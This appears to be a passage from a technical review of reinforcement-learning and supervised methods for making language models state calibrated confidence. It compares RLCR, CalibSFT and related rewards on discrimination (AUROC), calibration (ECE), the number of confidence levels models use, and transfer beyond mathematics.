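Over a set of answers with accuracy $\bar a$, Murphy's decomposition gives an average reward of

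$$\bar a^2-\text{reliability}+\text{resolution}.$$

Better sorting thus raises the reward as directly as better calibration does. The earlier model with four groups of questions and an accuracy of 0.70 earns an average reward of 0.4275 if it states 0.95 on everything. Stating 0.70 on everything raises this to 0.49, and stating the true chance for each group raises it to 0.5425. The first improvement requires only the same change on every question, but the second requires the model to tell the groups apart, so it may well come later in training or not at all.

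Some scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, cannot replace the Brier score. If a logarithmic score is added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 when the model states 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero receives almost 0, which is better. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but applies it to confidence in an answer the model has already given.

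Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out general conditions for avoiding this problem. For example, the Brier term must not have more weight than the correctness term. They also showed that if the model must choose from a fixed list of values, a suitable reward favors one of the two values on either side of the true chance that the answer is correct. A coarse scale therefore changes what the reward encourages only by rounding.

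Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Confidence score | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after training for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
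| Token probability, after training for correctness only | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier for the same answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with RLCR (62.1 percent) as with the ordinary reward (63.0 percent). Stated confidence went from hardly better than chance to nearly as good as token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and it was better than token probability on the other tasks. The improvement in ECE on HotpotQA therefore did not come only from lowering every confidence score.

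### Why clustering can survive reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR could still give clustered confidence scores. Their Qwen3-8B model was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. They argue that reinforcement learning does not easily make a model use scores it rarely states more often.

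Suppose a model has just written an answer and can state any of the values $c_1,\dots,c_K$. It gives the value $c_i$ a probability $\pi_i$, which it calculates from a raw score $\eta_i$ called a logit. Let $u_i$ be the expected Brier reward for stating $c_i$, and let $J$ be the average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

The gradient determines how much training raises or lowers each logit. It contains the probability $\pi_i$ as a factor, so a rarely stated confidence value has a small gradient even if it would receive a much higher reward than usual.

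For example, suppose the true chance of being right is 0.4, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.97 and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 with probability 0.01 each. The reward for each value is reduced by a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 0.4. The penalty is 0.01 for 0.5 and averages 0.296 over the model's choices. The gradient towards 0.5 is the probability of stating it times the difference between these penalties, which is 0.01 × 0.286, or about 0.0029. If all four values were equally likely, the average penalty would be 0.143 and the gradient would be 0.25 × 0.133, or about 0.033. The gradient is roughly a twelfth as large when the model nearly always states 0.95, even though 0.5 then improves more on the average penalty.

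Random sampling also makes it harder to train rarely used confidence values, because the model gets no direct feedback on a value it does not state. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question at each step, so a value the model states with probability 0.01 would appear in only about 8 percent of these groups.

The argument explains why learning could be slow, but it does not show that clustering must last. It treats each situation separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns on one can change its confidence on another. ConfTuner is also a partial counterexample. Its expected loss is $J$ with the sign reversed, so its gradients contain the same factor $\pi_i$, yet it raised Ministral's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.52 to 0.79. The main difference is that ConfTuner calculates its loss from the probabilities of all the confidence tokens at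 every step, whether or not the model states them. The rare sampling of some confidence levels may therefore be more of an obstacle than small gradients.

Wang and colleagues also report that their models stated fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average in eight attempts at a question. This shows limited exploration, but a well-trained model should not vary its confidence much between answers that are equally likely to be right. Discrimination depends more on whether its confidence differs between correct and incorrect answers.

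### Broadening the values first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of about 37,000 mathematics problems and calculated a target confidence for each answer:

$$c^*=\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 z .$$

Here $q$ is the share of the 50 answers that were right, and $z$ is 1 if the answer being scored is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solved a problem in 30 of its 50 attempts, the target is 0.80 for a right answer and 0.30 for a wrong one. The target reflects both the difficulty of the problem and whether the particular answer is right.

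Many problems were so easy or so hard that 61 percent of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore took 349 answers for each of 100 target values. The model learned to state the target confidence for all the answers, but to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the mixed target has the same optimal confidence as the plain right-or-wrong label. However, their supervised training uses the ordinary token loss. Before the sample is balanced, a model that cannot tell which answers to the 30-in-50 problem are right would learn to state 0.80 on a random 60 percent of them and 0.30 on the rest. Its average confidence would be correct, but the random variation would make its Brier score 0.06 higher than if it always stated 0.60. Some of the variety that CalibSFT creates could therefore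 be noise that reinforcement learning would have to remove.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with five reward methods (RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, CoCA, DCPO and C3RL), starting either from the original model or from CalibSFT. C3RL has only ten confidence levels. It comes from *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), which uses stated confidence to decide when to stop sampling answers. The table shows averages over eight mathematics datasets, with the results for training that started from CalibSFT to the right of each arrow.

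| Method | Number of levels | Share of answers on top three values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 16 → 87 | 68% → 21% | 0.824 → 0.863 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 8 → 58 | 92% → 24% | 0.811 → 0.870 |
| CoCA | 13 → 48 | 77% → 30% | 0.807 → 0.856 |
| DCPO | 16 → 73 | 81% → 42% | 0.782 → 0.851 |
| C3RL | 9 → 10 | 96% → 71% | 0.684 → 0.797 |

Spread and discrimination increased for all five methods. For RLCR, ECE also fell from 0.145 to 0.086. The improvement in AUROC was much larger than the variation between repeated training runs (standard deviation 0.004 without CalibSFT and 0.002 with it).

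However, using more confidence values did not always go with a higher AUROC. Rewarding Doubt without CalibSFT used about eight values per dataset and put 92 percent of its answers on three of them, but its AUROC was only 0.013 below RLCR's. After CalibSFT, it used fewer values than RLCR but had a higher AUROC.

ECE can hide an improvement in discrimination. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, DCPO alone had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.593. Its confidence stayed close to its average accuracy but did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Starting DCPO from CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.759 but worsened ECE to 0.136.

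The experiment does not establish that the wider range of values caused the gains, because CalibSFT also gives the model extra training on which of its answers are right. Sampling the answers for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 127 for RLCR itself, and the experiment does not include a comparison with RLCR given the same amount of extra computing.

Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of spreading out confidence values when they compare CalibSFT with and without balanced targets, before any reinforcement learning. The balanced model used 86 values and put 47 percent of its answers on the top three. The unbalanced model used 22 and put 92 percent on the top three, but it had the higher AUROC (0.817 compared with 0.799) and the better Brier score (0.166 compared with 0.173). Its ECE was slightly worse (0.164 compared with 0.142). Spreading out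 the values therefore slightly worsened discrimination at this stage. The wider range might still help later by giving reinforcement learning more values to try, but testing that would require a reinforcement-learning run from the unbalanced model, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

A reward could also target the ranking of answers directly. Tan and colleagues describe a recent reward based on the curve of error against the share of answers accepted. They note that it is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not necessarily encourage calibrated confidence. ORCE, a 2026 method its developers call "order-aware", has a similar aim but was not among the five in the comparison.

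### Two conflicting results for RLCR

Wang and colleagues write that RLCR improves calibration without improving discrimination. In their training curves for RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, ECE falls from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC falls from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. But in their final results on mathematics, RLCR has an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

The two sets of figures probably come from different questions. The original model's ECE was 0.344 in the final results and 0.339 on held-out problems from the training collection, but the training curves start at about 0.25. If the curves describe training batches, they exclude every question whose eight attempts were all correct or all incorrect, because the researchers discarded those groups.

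That selection could change the results considerably. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90 percent of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10 percent right. A model that states 0.9 on every easy question and 0.1 on every hard one has an overall AUROC of 0.90. Within any single question, its AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. It would score well on a test that mixes easy and hard questions and much worse on one where most questions are of similar difficulty. RLCR may have taught the model to recognize hard questions while making it slightly worse at recognizing its mistakes on a given question.

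The results on individual tests are consistent with this. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.819 to 0.936 on AIME 2024 and from 0.761 to 0.941 on AIME 2026. Each contest has 30 mathematics problems, and the model answered every problem 32 times, so confidence that separates the problems it usually solves from those it usually gets wrong is enough for a high AUROC. On MinervaMath, AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.616.

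CalibSFT, whose targets separate right and wrong answers to the same problem, had the opposite pattern. It raised RLCR's AUROC on MinervaMath from 0.616 to 0.730 but slightly lowered it on both AIME contests. Calculating AUROC separately within and between questions would test this explanation.

### How many levels are worth training

Wang and colleagues also varied the confidence format while keeping the same training answers. The table shows AUROC after RLCR, with and without CalibSFT.

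| Format | Possible values | Mathematics, RLCR alone | Mathematics, with CalibSFT | Other tasks, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 3 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| Integers from 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.790 | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.861 | 0.712 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

With CalibSFT, going from three values to ten raised AUROC on mathematics by 0.046, and going from ten to 21 raised it by another 0.019. The next 80 values added less than 0.003, which is about the difference between repeated training runs. The rounding formula also predicts a very small gain. The two probability formats have identical results for RLCR alone, so they probably share one training run.

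The finest scale had a clearer advantage in ECE, which fell from 0.121 to 0.086. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a confidence by at most 0.025, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The choice of bin edges or chance differences between runs may explain some of it.

Even after this training, the stated number left out a little useful information. Replacing it with an expected-digit score for the first decimal raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.863 to 0.877, and from 0.824 to 0.836 for RLCR without CalibSFT. Expected digits gave a gain of similar size in Qwen3-32B without confidence training.

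### Transfer to other tasks

Supervised training on mathematics can worsen discrimination on other subjects. CalibSFT alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.799 but lowered it from 0.657 to 0.612 on eight datasets of general questions. The decline was largest on trivia, where AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.641 on TriviaQA. Average ECE on the general questions improved from 0.469 to 0.255, so the model's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy even though it separated correct from incorrect answers less well.

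ConfTuner had a similar problem when Li and colleagues used it to train Llama on school mathematics instead of HotpotQA. The model's AUROC on HotpotQA fell from 0.688 before training to 0.655, although the model improved on two of the other three datasets.

The choice of training examples may explain part of CalibSFT's decline. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues used only problems that the model solved in 10 to 90 percent of attempts, with one right and one wrong answer to each. With the same formula for the targets, AUROC on general questions was 0.678, slightly higher than before training. This version also trained for fewer steps, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

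Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT reversed the decline. With RLCR, AUROC on the general questions reached 0.713, compared with 0.694 for RLCR alone, and ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. The wider spread of confidence values carried over from mathematics to these questions more fully than the gain in discrimination. CalibSFT increased the number of confidence levels from 19 to 95 and cut the share of answers on the top three values from 66 to 10 percent, but AUROC rose by only 0.019, compared with 0.040 on mathematics.

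Park and colleagues tested transfer to facts that a model could not have seen in its original training. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about invented events, then trained its yes-or-no reports using only real trivia. On the invented events, the reports' d′, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The same kind of training had raised it from 0.20 to 0.93 on real trivia. Much of the improvement carried over to new facts, although the task was still answering short factual questions.

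On unfamiliar tasks, even the best results for selective prediction fall well short of what a perfect ordering of answers by confidence would allow. Wang and colleagues looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a fixed limit with 95 percent confidence. On mathematics, with a limit of 10 percent, CalibSFT raised the share of answers that RLCR could accept from 31 to 63 percent, compared with 82 percent for a perfect ordering. On the general questions, with a limit of 20 percent, none of the five reward methods had a qualifying threshold without CalibSFT. With it, the methods could accept between 17 and 23 percent of answers, compared with 55 percent for a perfect ordering.
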